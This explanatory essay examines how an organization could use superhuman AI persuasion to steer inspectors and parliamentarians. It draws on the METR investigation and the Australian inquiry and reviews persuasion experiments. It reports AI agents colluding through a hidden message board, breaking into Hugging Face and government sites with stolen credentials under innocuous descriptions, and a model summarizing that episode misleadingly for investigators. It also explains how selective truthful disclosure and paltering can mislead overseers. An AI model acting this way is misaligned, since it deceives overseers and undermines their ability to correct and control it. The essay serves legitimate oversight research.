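# Superhuman AI persuasion as a threat to inspectors and parliamentarians

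## Overseers, their dependence on the organization, and the argument

Superhuman AI persuasion is an AI system's ability to change what people believe or do by communicating with them, better than the best human persuaders can under comparable conditions. Most writing on the subject concerns voters, consumers and chatbot users. A narrower worry is that an organization running very capable AI could use it on the inspectors and parliamentarians who oversee that organization. The organization could shape what they believe, what they investigate and how they vote without telling them anything false.

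In this argument, overseers are inspectors, or members of a parliamentary or similar body, whose job is to check an organization and who can report, object or vote. The organization runs highly capable AI and supplies much of what its overseers know. No joint international AI body of this kind exists, so the argument concerns proposed ones. One example is a laboratory that several states would own together, modeled on CERN, the European particle physics center, with its own inspectorate and an assembly of parliamentarians from the member states. Evidence on how its overseers would fare has to come from international bodies in other fields, and from the outsiders who tried in 2026 to find out what had gone wrong inside an AI company.

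### What overseers do and decide

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. A state declares what material it holds and where. The inspectors count and measure it, take samples, read the operator's records and compare the results with the declaration. They cannot punish anyone, but their findings go through the agency's Director General to a Board of Governors of 35 states, which decides whether a state has broken its obligations and can report that state to the UN Security Council.

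Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons do similar work at chemical plants. When one state demands a surprise inspection of another, the organization's Executive Council has twelve hours to stop it by a three-quarters majority vote.

Parliamentary overseers work mostly by questioning and voting. Members of the European Parliament question the European Commission, set up committees of inquiry and vote each year on whether to approve how the Commission spent the budget. They can also vote to make the whole Commission resign, which requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. Before such votes, members mainly read and listen, and much of what they read comes from the Commission.

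All these overseers rely on the organization they oversee for documents, explanations of what the documents mean, technical expertise, and access to sites and systems. Nuclear inspectors can partly remedy this by sending samples to a laboratory that the operator does not control. Overseers of AI have few independent checks of this kind. Logs of what an AI agent did are stored on the developer's servers and are often too long for any person to read.

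### METR at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had found a way to communicate through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The three described their access in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

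OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To test whether the material was complete, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

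They had to rely on OpenAI for other things. They could not run the internal research model behind roughly 95% of the agents; OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. They also had to request data from OpenAI because they could not pull it from the company's infrastructure themselves. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They received the broader set on the third visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

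OpenAI set the dates in scope. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. Redwood Research noted that the agreement also excluded the unauthorized message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, though METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

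The investigators were most dependent when interpreting the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR conceded that its staff had to defer to the model "to a substantial extent in practice."

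In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a draft change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous description. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model built by the company under investigation, summarized the episode without spelling out that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged the summary substantially misleading. When the investigators ordered a second review, another instance of the model suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR saw no outright lie in either text and had no specific evidence of intent, but the overseers had still received a wrong impression.

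METR also depends on companies' goodwill. It took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and it wrote that fear of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had affected judgment calls in the drafting. It stood by its conclusions and praised OpenAI as forthcoming. The praise had some basis, since OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to repair weaknesses they had found. But METR's staff could not run the main model at OpenAI, and how the behavior arose in training was out of scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

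### The Australian inquiry

*From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that both houses of the Australian Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on August 20, 2026. Its 12 members came from Labor, the Liberals and independents, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. On October 6 the committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, because OpenAI agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Kwon apologized and, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it.

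OpenAI reported the incident late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in Parliament on November 23, seven weeks after the hearing. An agent entered the portal on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12 and wrote to Services Australia, the agency in charge, on September 10, at an address for tips from the public. Services Australia could then check some things itself. Its penetration testers helped confirm that the weakness was real, and its analysts went through its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI described. But the Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency, had to ask OpenAI for context on what the agent had been doing.

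OpenAI wrote that its review found no evidence of access to "patient-level records, personal information or credentials." Eight days later, a briefing for the minister reported no evidence of access to the same three categories, in the same order. The minister first read about the breach in terms the company had chosen. Nothing suggests that the briefing's statement was wrong, and the agency was checking its own logs by then, so the statement may rest on the agency's work as well as on OpenAI's.

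The committee had less direct access to the evidence than the agency did. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had found no other incidents involving Australian websites, that it now monitored models in training in real time, and that it used a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The assurance about further incidents rested on OpenAI's own review of some 50 petabytes of data, which it was conducting with its own AI models on about 7,000 processors at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Anthropic, a rival developer, told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case in Australia. No parliamentary committee has the means to repeat searches of that size.

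OpenAI also decided who would speak for it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

A quarrel two weeks later exposed the committee's shortage of expertise. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, had written in The Guardian that the committee should have asked Kwon harder questions. When Walsh appeared before the committee, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied them (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). A committee that needs an outside academic to write its difficult questions is poorly placed to notice which questions a witness would prefer to avoid.

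The members were not docile despite their dependence. Their final report made 46 recommendations. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists among them a standing parliamentary committee on AI and mandatory independent evaluation. The members envisaged evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access," so they had evidently understood how little they could see themselves. There is no sign, in Canberra or in METR's account, that OpenAI used a persuasive AI on its overseers. The two cases establish only that overseers depend on the organization they oversee, as the argument requires.

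### Persuasion, manipulation, lying and paltering

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether through honest argument or trickery. It does not require intent. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) leaves intent out of its definition of AI persuasion because a system may change its users' beliefs in ways its designers never planned.

Suppose inspectors ask an organization whether any of its agents left their test environment in the past three months. An official who knows that one did but answers no is lying, which means asserting something he believes is false so that others will believe it. If he hands over four internal audits that found nothing and withholds a fifth that found an escape, he is engaging in selective disclosure, which means reporting true findings that help his case and omitting those that hurt it. If he replies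 that the alarm did not sound in those three months, knowing that someone had switched it off for most of that time, he is paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

Manipulation is harder to define. The word usually refers to influence that bypasses a person's judgment, for example through flattery, fear or fatigue, whereas honest argument gives the person reasons to weigh. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on language models, notes that there may often be no clear line between the two, and gives the selective use of facts to support a case as an example. Anyone who enforces a rule against manipulation therefore has to decide when selection has gone too far, and cannot do so without knowing what the speaker left out.

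Superhuman persuasion also doesn't imply that listeners are unable to resist, only that an AI is more persuasive than humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. Yet among participants who initially opposed the position at issue, more than half still did not support it after talking with the AI; 48% did, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with the different groups of human persuaders. This matters for remedies because a good procedure may protect listeners from a speaker who is merely better than everyone else, whereas the only defense against an irresistible speaker is not to listen.

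### The argument in five premises

The case that an organization could steer its overseers in this way runs as follows.

1. The organization's AI out-persuades human advocates. The relevant humans are those who would otherwise speak for the organization or against it: its officials and lawyers, its critics, the overseers' own staff. Researchers score persuaders by their persuasive effect, which is the difference in average agreement, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who had the persuasive conversation and a control group.

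2. Overseers must listen to it. They cannot do their work without the organization's documents and explanations. Once the organization's staff research and write with AI, its influence reaches overseers even when a human being delivers the briefing.

3. True statements suffice, so a ban on lying does not help. An organization with a thousand accurate findings can choose the fifty that serve it. Burtell and Woodside take up a distinction from earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues between narrow truthfulness, which consists in not stating falsehoods, and broad truthfulness, which also excludes using true statements to mislead. They thought the broad kind probably more desirable and the narrow kind more feasible. If so, the rule that an institution can most easily enforce is one that paltering satisfies.

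4. Shifted beliefs or attention change agendas and votes. Influence may fall on an agenda setter, whoever decides which questions overseers examine or which proposals they vote on. It may also fall on a pivotal member, one whose change of mind would change the result.

5. Overseers cannot notice and correct for this. Noticing is the easier half. Every inspector knows that the organization has an interest in a good report, but that knowledge does not reveal which facts are missing or how far to discount the ones on the table. An overseer who discounts everything throws away true information along with the slant.

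If these premises hold, the organization could shape its overseers' conclusions without breaking any rule about honesty. The argument depends on all five premises, but each is a matter of degree, and rules can change some of them. A treaty or a parliament can arrange the proceedings so that overseers don't have to listen to the organization's AI, or can also hear other sources. Overseers' ability to correct for slant depends partly on adversarial briefing, in which someone with access to the same evidence has a duty to answer the organization before the overseers decide.

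The method is largely old, since lobbyists have always chosen which facts to present and overseers have always had to deal with that. AI would change the quantity and cost. Burtell and Woodside point out that an AI system can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will persuade best, that it does not tire, and that it can adjust its approach based on its other conversations. An organization could give every member of an assembly an AI that is available at any hour, which it cannot do with first-rate lobbyists. The argument therefore keeps some force even if the AI is only as good as a skilled human, although the claim that it out-persuades everyone else would then be false.

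Burtell and Woodside also list disadvantages an AI has in persuading people. It has no body or manner with which to win trust, it has no first-hand experience, and people may distrust a system they know a company controls. Overseers have more reason than most people to distrust such a system.

### Where the argument comes from

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman in her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*. She doubted that AI would change minds quickly, because evolution should have left people hard to sway on important matters in short exchanges with strangers they do not trust. She expected an assistant to gain more influence over a long period, as users who found it reliable on questions they could check came to believe it on questions they could not, and as it began to filter what they read. An inspector who uses a helpful AI system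 from the inspected organization is in much the same position.

Barnes also argued that it is easier to train a system to persuade than to explain correctly, because any rater can report being persuaded, while only an expert can tell whether an explanation is right. She was writing about society at large, and guessed that the danger was perhaps a tenth as large as that from AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. Oversight comes up mainly in one of her pessimistic scenarios, where companies threatened with regulation use popular chatbots to turn the public against it.

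Burtell and Woodside linked AI persuasion to control. They warned that if AI systems became more persuasive than, say, 99% of people, human beliefs might come to depend on the small group that administers the systems, or might drift toward whatever the systems had incentives to promote. They had no measurements of their own to support this. They considered bans, labels, truthfulness requirements and legal liability, and concluded that none would be airtight.

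Altman posted on X in October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. He gave no argument, and as the head of an AI company he was hardly a neutral forecaster. But the order he predicted matters for institutions, because if he was right, overseers would face superhumanly persuasive AI before they had AI capable enough to do the checking for them.

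None of the three wrote about inspectorates or assemblies. Hackenburg and colleagues come closer when they warn that persuasive AI systems with misaligned objectives could sway the judgments of the people who audit them. The five premises apply equally to an obedient system whose operators want a favorable report, because they do not require the AI to have aims of its own.

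## What experiments have measured about AI and human persuaders

Researchers have tested the argument's first premise, that an organization's AI out-persuades human advocates, more directly than its other premises. Until about 2024, they mostly compared short written messages, and AI systems persuaded people about as well as human writers did. Later studies tested live conversations, and in 2026 AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing strangers' minds in text chats.

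### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Researchers recruit paid participants through an online platform such as Prolific. Each participant reads a statement about public policy and rates their agreement with it, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a persuader or to a control group. The persuader argues for the statement in a text chat, while the control group does something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' averages.

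The control group is necessary because people's answers drift even when nobody argues with them. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, the control group ends at 51 and the persuaded group ends at 63. The effect is 12 points, because the persuaded group would have risen one point anyway. The first rating makes the comparison more precise, since people's views before a conversation largely predict their views after it.

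An effect of one point means that the average rating moved by one hundredth of the scale. A 13-point effect could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that a quarter of the participants moved by 52 and the rest not at all, so the average alone doesn't show how many people changed sides.

Some studies use other measures, so their figures are not interchangeable. One quiz experiment measured how often people gave the answer the persuader wanted. Political scientists at Yale measured the share of participants who supported a policy, so an effect of 20 means that 20 more people in every hundred supported it. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

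### Early comparisons

Huang and Wang pooled the early research in a 2023 meta-analysis. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, early studies found that AI systems were on average no more persuasive than human communicators, and that those facing professional debaters could not match their rhetoric.

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, including the theory that the moon landings were faked. The result drew attention because such beliefs are thought to resist argument. But the study had no human persuader for comparison, so it did not show whether a well-informed person would have done as well. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap in most research on AI conversations.

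Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger language models are more persuasive in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US policy issues and tested the messages on 25,982 American adults. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in a model's parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, added about 2.9 points (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm). Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters therefore added as much persuasiveness as going from 70 billion to 700 billion, although the second step is far more expensive.

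None of the 24 models wrote messages that were significantly more persuasive than the researchers' own. The larger models' advantage over smaller ones also faded once the researchers adjusted for how reliably each model wrote coherent, on-topic text. The largest models already did this perfectly, so the researchers expected larger models to be only slightly more persuasive. That forecast applied only to single messages of 150 to 250 words, which gave readers no chance to ask questions.

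### Conversations and incentives

In an early study published in 2025, Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human persuaders in online conversations about political questions. They ran two comparisons of 300 participants each, and in one of them the persuader could use personal information about the participant. GPT-4 was more likely than the humans to increase agreement, but the humans were not paid extra for succeeding.

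In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025, revised 2026), Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 354 people to persuade others who were taking a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer the researchers had assigned them to promote, which was correct about half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, tried to persuade a separate group of 354 quiz takers, and another 180 took the quiz alone.

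A quiz taker who ignored the persuader would have picked the promoted answer about half the time. Quiz takers picked it 59.9% of the time with a human persuader and 67.5% with Claude. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it promoted the right answer and 10.3 when it promoted the wrong one. The lead started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. Most of that decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Its success did not fall significantly when it argued for the right one.

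A second model, DeepSeek v3, was only slightly more persuasive than the humans overall, and the difference could have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues also had to compare it with the human persuaders from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to face the model or a human. By 2025, at least one AI could persuade people better than motivated amateurs could, though its advantage shrank somewhat as people became familiar with it.

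### What makes an AI more persuasive

The largest study tested what makes one AI more persuasive than another and included no human persuaders. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models, which between them argued for 707 political positions. The chats lasted nine minutes on average.

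AI models were more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.6. The 2024 tests of single messages had therefore understated how persuasive the models could be.

A model's size mattered less to its persuasiveness than its training and instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would add about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that experts believe to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves.

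The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used more than 56,000 conversations to build a model that predicted how much each possible reply would shift a listener's opinion. At every turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Burtell and Woodside had described this technique as a possibility in 2023. The technique raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average gain for the leading commercial models was only 0.6 points.

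The researchers tried eight sets of instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to present facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to hold the kind of long, sympathetic conversation that canvassers use, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Personal information about the listener added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. The team estimated that combining the best choices of model, instructions, training and personalization would produce an effect of 15.9 points.

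An organization that trains its own models controls the most effective of these methods. Psychologically profiling each overseer appears to add little persuasive power, so rules that protect overseers' personal data would reduce that power only slightly.

The size of the effect also depends on the topic. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarizes experiments that Lin and colleagues ran around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. Support for the candidate the AI supported rose by about 2 to 3 points. The effect reached double digits when the subject was a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. One plausible reason is that few people had a settled opinion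 on the ballot measure, while nearly everyone had one on Trump.

### Studies that found no AI advantage

In 2025, Chen and colleagues compared AI chats with videos of human advocates. In their first experiment, 5,198 people either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about immigrants' access to cheaper college tuition or watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case. On a five-point scale, the AI moved opinion by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. People responded equally well whether the AI presented itself as an AI or as a human. The second experiment, with 5,267 participants, compared a newer Claude model with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The advertisements did as well as the AI on one measure and slightly better on another.

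*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favor, too small to distinguish from zero.

That average combines very different experiments. Seven of its 12 estimates came from single messages, and several of those tested GPT-3, a model from 2020. Nearly half of the participants came from Chen and colleagues' two experiments, which compared an AI conversation with a human video. Hölbling and colleagues found signs that AI did better in conversation than in single messages, but they warned that 12 estimates are too few to separate the effects of format, model and topic. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, so it missed the later experiments that set newer models against champion debaters and professional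 canvassers. The result is good evidence against a general AI advantage in the early experiments, but it is little evidence about later ones.

Two of the Yale researchers and a colleague from the same team changed their conclusion a year later. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested newer models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. On immigration, the AI models raised the share of supporters by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but the 5.9 came from their 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the samples, because a technical fault had left the new study's video blank. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

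The models had improved, and they also wrote more. The median chatbot produced 614 words per conversation in the first 2026 experiment and 757 in the second, up from 258 and 281 in 2025. In both years the human persuader appeared only in a short video and could not answer questions, so the experiments do not show how the same models would have done against a person who could reply.

### AI against champions and professionals

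In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 live conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy positions before and after a text chat, without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The median chat took 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuading models came from four companies and included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All were instructed to rely on information, the approach recommended in the Science study.

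The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which positions they could argue best, and everyone in the experiments argued those positions. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had each held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. Top performers in every group except the ordinary online workers could win up to £1,000.

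| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 4 days' notice, about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 3 weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
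| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | As above, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was about 13 points. Skill and preparation clearly helped the humans, since the debaters moved people almost twice as far as the ordinary online workers. Even so, the AI was more persuasive on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 participant subgroups the team examined. More people dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI in the first two experiments, but the AI still led under pessimistic assumptions about the missing participants.

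Because a group average could hide one or two exceptional people, the team estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Persuaders had few conversations each, with group averages ranging from about 8 to 25, so the statistical model pulled individual scores toward the group average, which makes exceptional persuaders harder to detect. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 persuaders scored significantly above the AI. Chance would produce about 16 such scores if every human had been exactly as good as the AI.

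### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Chess and Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them, and the researchers gave 43 of the debaters a similar opportunity. A coaching tool let them talk with the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their past conversations had changed the listener's view. They could also pick any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written in their place.

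The debaters learned to imitate the AI to some extent. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 afterwards.

The researchers then slowed the AI's replies and shortened its messages to roughly match the human debaters. In the first experiment, the debaters had averaged about 54 words and 95 seconds per message, while the AI had written 294 words and replied in under a second. Now the AI had to wait about 92 seconds before replying and average roughly 51 words per message. The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day to correct the running average. For example, if the average had been 60 words halfway through, the next target would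 have been 42.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was limited to human length and speed. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better for the AI. The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the AI without limits, though its conversations had about as many exchanges.

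The AI's advantage depended on how much text it produced in a given time. With the same number of words and the same time, it was about as persuasive as a coached champion, and anyone can run thousands of copies of it. The rules of the experiment may have widened the gap in output, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while the other person was writing. A lawyer or critic who could paste in ready answers would have been faster.

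### Claim density as an explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text persuades because it contains more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans was no longer significant.

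Participants' ratings fit this account. When the AI had to slow down, participants rated it about 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and teaching them something. Its ratings for understanding and enjoyment fell by about half as much, and participants found it more human. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than word count did.

The 2025 study in Science had found a similar pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effect across all their conditions, and that each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The number of claims mattered much more than their accuracy.

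The coached debaters fit the theory less well. Their claims per conversation rose by 54%, or about 1.6, which implies an increase from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive, as it should have been if only the number of claims mattered. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something else in their conversations made up the difference. The researchers' analysis offers tentative support for this. When they included the slowed AI, humans came out 1.4 points ahead of AI at the same number of claims, though the result fell just short of statistical significance.

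Chen and colleagues found stronger contrary evidence when they used the same instructions to rely on information and saw no overall benefit. The instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's persuasive effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. When another model rated 4,790 of the conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers had almost no relation to changes in opinion. Urging people to do something concrete, such as calling a representative, had the strongest link to those changes.

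The two findings may be partly compatible. The Yale ratings measure how prominently a chatbot used evidence, not how many claims it made, and chatbots that write more than 600 words make many claims whatever their instructions. The ratings also show only correlations, since a chatbot may urge action mostly when the listener already seems to agree. Still, telling an AI to use facts evidently does not work for every model.

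Confident language may also explain the AI's advantage. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's lead in the quiz was linked to its use of words like "completely" and "totally". But in the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the humans did and was still more persuasive.

Throughput is the better-established cause, because the researchers varied it directly and the lead vanished. Claim density is their best explanation of why throughput matters, but it doesn't explain how the claims persuade listeners. Each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that moves a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Warning listeners not to be impressed by the number of arguments would help only in the last case.

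### Donations

Agreeing with a statement costs participants no money, so the fourth experiment measured how much they would donate. They received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. This time the AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

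Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking with the AI, and those who gave also gave more. The AI therefore changed what people did, not only what they told researchers. But the sums were tiny, people may treat a bonus they have just received differently from money in their wallets, and asking for part of a £1 bonus is very different from asking an inspector to close a file.

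### How long the effects last

Most persuasive effects fade over time. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 Science study, and about a third of the effect remained in Lin and colleagues' election experiment. The effect lasted better in Chen and colleagues' immigration study, where over half remained after five weeks for both the AI and the human video.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, contacting their participants again in September 2026. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 of about 4,000 people rated their statements again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had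 a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

The AI's lead after these months was 1.5 points. This is small but hard to attribute to politeness toward the researchers, since participants who only wanted to please them would have had little reason to keep doing so months later. The team preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up, so this result deserves somewhat less weight.

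Whether a fading effect protects an official depends on how soon they act after being persuaded. Most of the effect would remain when a parliamentarian votes the day after a briefing. An inspector who writes an annual report would have lost most of it, unless the conversations continued. None of these studies covered months of regular contact with the same AI. Repetition might renew the effect or build on it, as Barnes expected in 2021. People might also learn to discount the persuader, as quiz takers did when Claude kept steering them toward wrong answers.

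### What "superhuman" means in these results

These results show superhuman AI persuasion in text chat when each side works at its natural pace, with AI ahead of the skilled groups by about 4 to 6 points. When both sides must write equally briefly and slowly, AI only matches coached champions. The first comparison is the relevant one for an organization that faces no limits, because it has no reason to slow its AI down.

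"Superhuman" here applies only to persuasion by text. A human advocate in the room has a voice, a face and a reputation, and might do better than the same person typing. Experiments that compared video with text in political messaging found only small gains from video, which gives some reason to doubt that speech alone would close the gap with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues tested debaters and canvassers but not negotiators, salespeople or politicians, who might do better.

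The persuaders and listeners in these experiments were strangers who met for a few minutes, and no persuader had a record that the listener could check. An adviser whom a member of parliament has trusted for ten years has an advantage that none of these debaters had. By Barnes's argument, though, a reliable AI system could earn the same advantage over time.

The results are also averages across many people and ten chosen issues. They support a prediction that AI would move a large group further than human advocates would, but not a prediction of what a particular committee chair will conclude after a particular briefing. Each conversation had only one advocate, so participants gave their final ratings without hearing the kind of reply that a well-prepared opponent with equal knowledge of the case would give in a hearing.

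## Persuading without false statements

The AI persuaders in these experiments were free to make false statements, and some often did. An organization under oversight has more to lose from lying than an anonymous chatbot does, since inspectors who catch it may stop believing anything it tells them. The argument's third premise is that the organization can be persuasive enough using only true statements. Economists have worked out how far truthful persuasion can move a perfectly rational listener, and a 2026 experiment tested how instructing an AI to be accurate affects its persuasiveness.

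### A truthful test that favors its designer

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a persuader can benefit even when the listener reasons flawlessly and knows what the persuader wants. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case and must report the full outcome to a judge. The example's numbers also apply to an overseer who approves or rejects AI systems.

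Suppose 30 of every 100 systems the organization submits are safe, and the overseer knows this. She approves a system only if she thinks it at least 50% likely to be safe, so without further information she rejects them all. If a test always distinguished safe systems from unsafe ones, she would approve 30. The organization commits to a different test, which passes every safe system and passes an unsafe one with probability 3/7. It tells the overseer exactly how the test works and reports every result truthfully.

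All 30 safe systems pass, as do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, which means a system that passes has a 50% chance of being safe. That just meets the overseer's standard, so she approves each system that passes. (The model assumes that a listener who is exactly indifferent does what the persuader prefers.) She approves 60% of the systems although she knows that only 30% are safe, and every report she received was true.

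The overseer has reasoned correctly. Under Bayes's rule, her beliefs after the test need only average out to her belief before it, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The organization benefits because she can only approve or reject a system. When a system fails, her estimate drops from 30% to zero, which doesn't hurt the organization because she would have rejected that system anyway. When a system passes, her estimate rises to 50% and she approves it.

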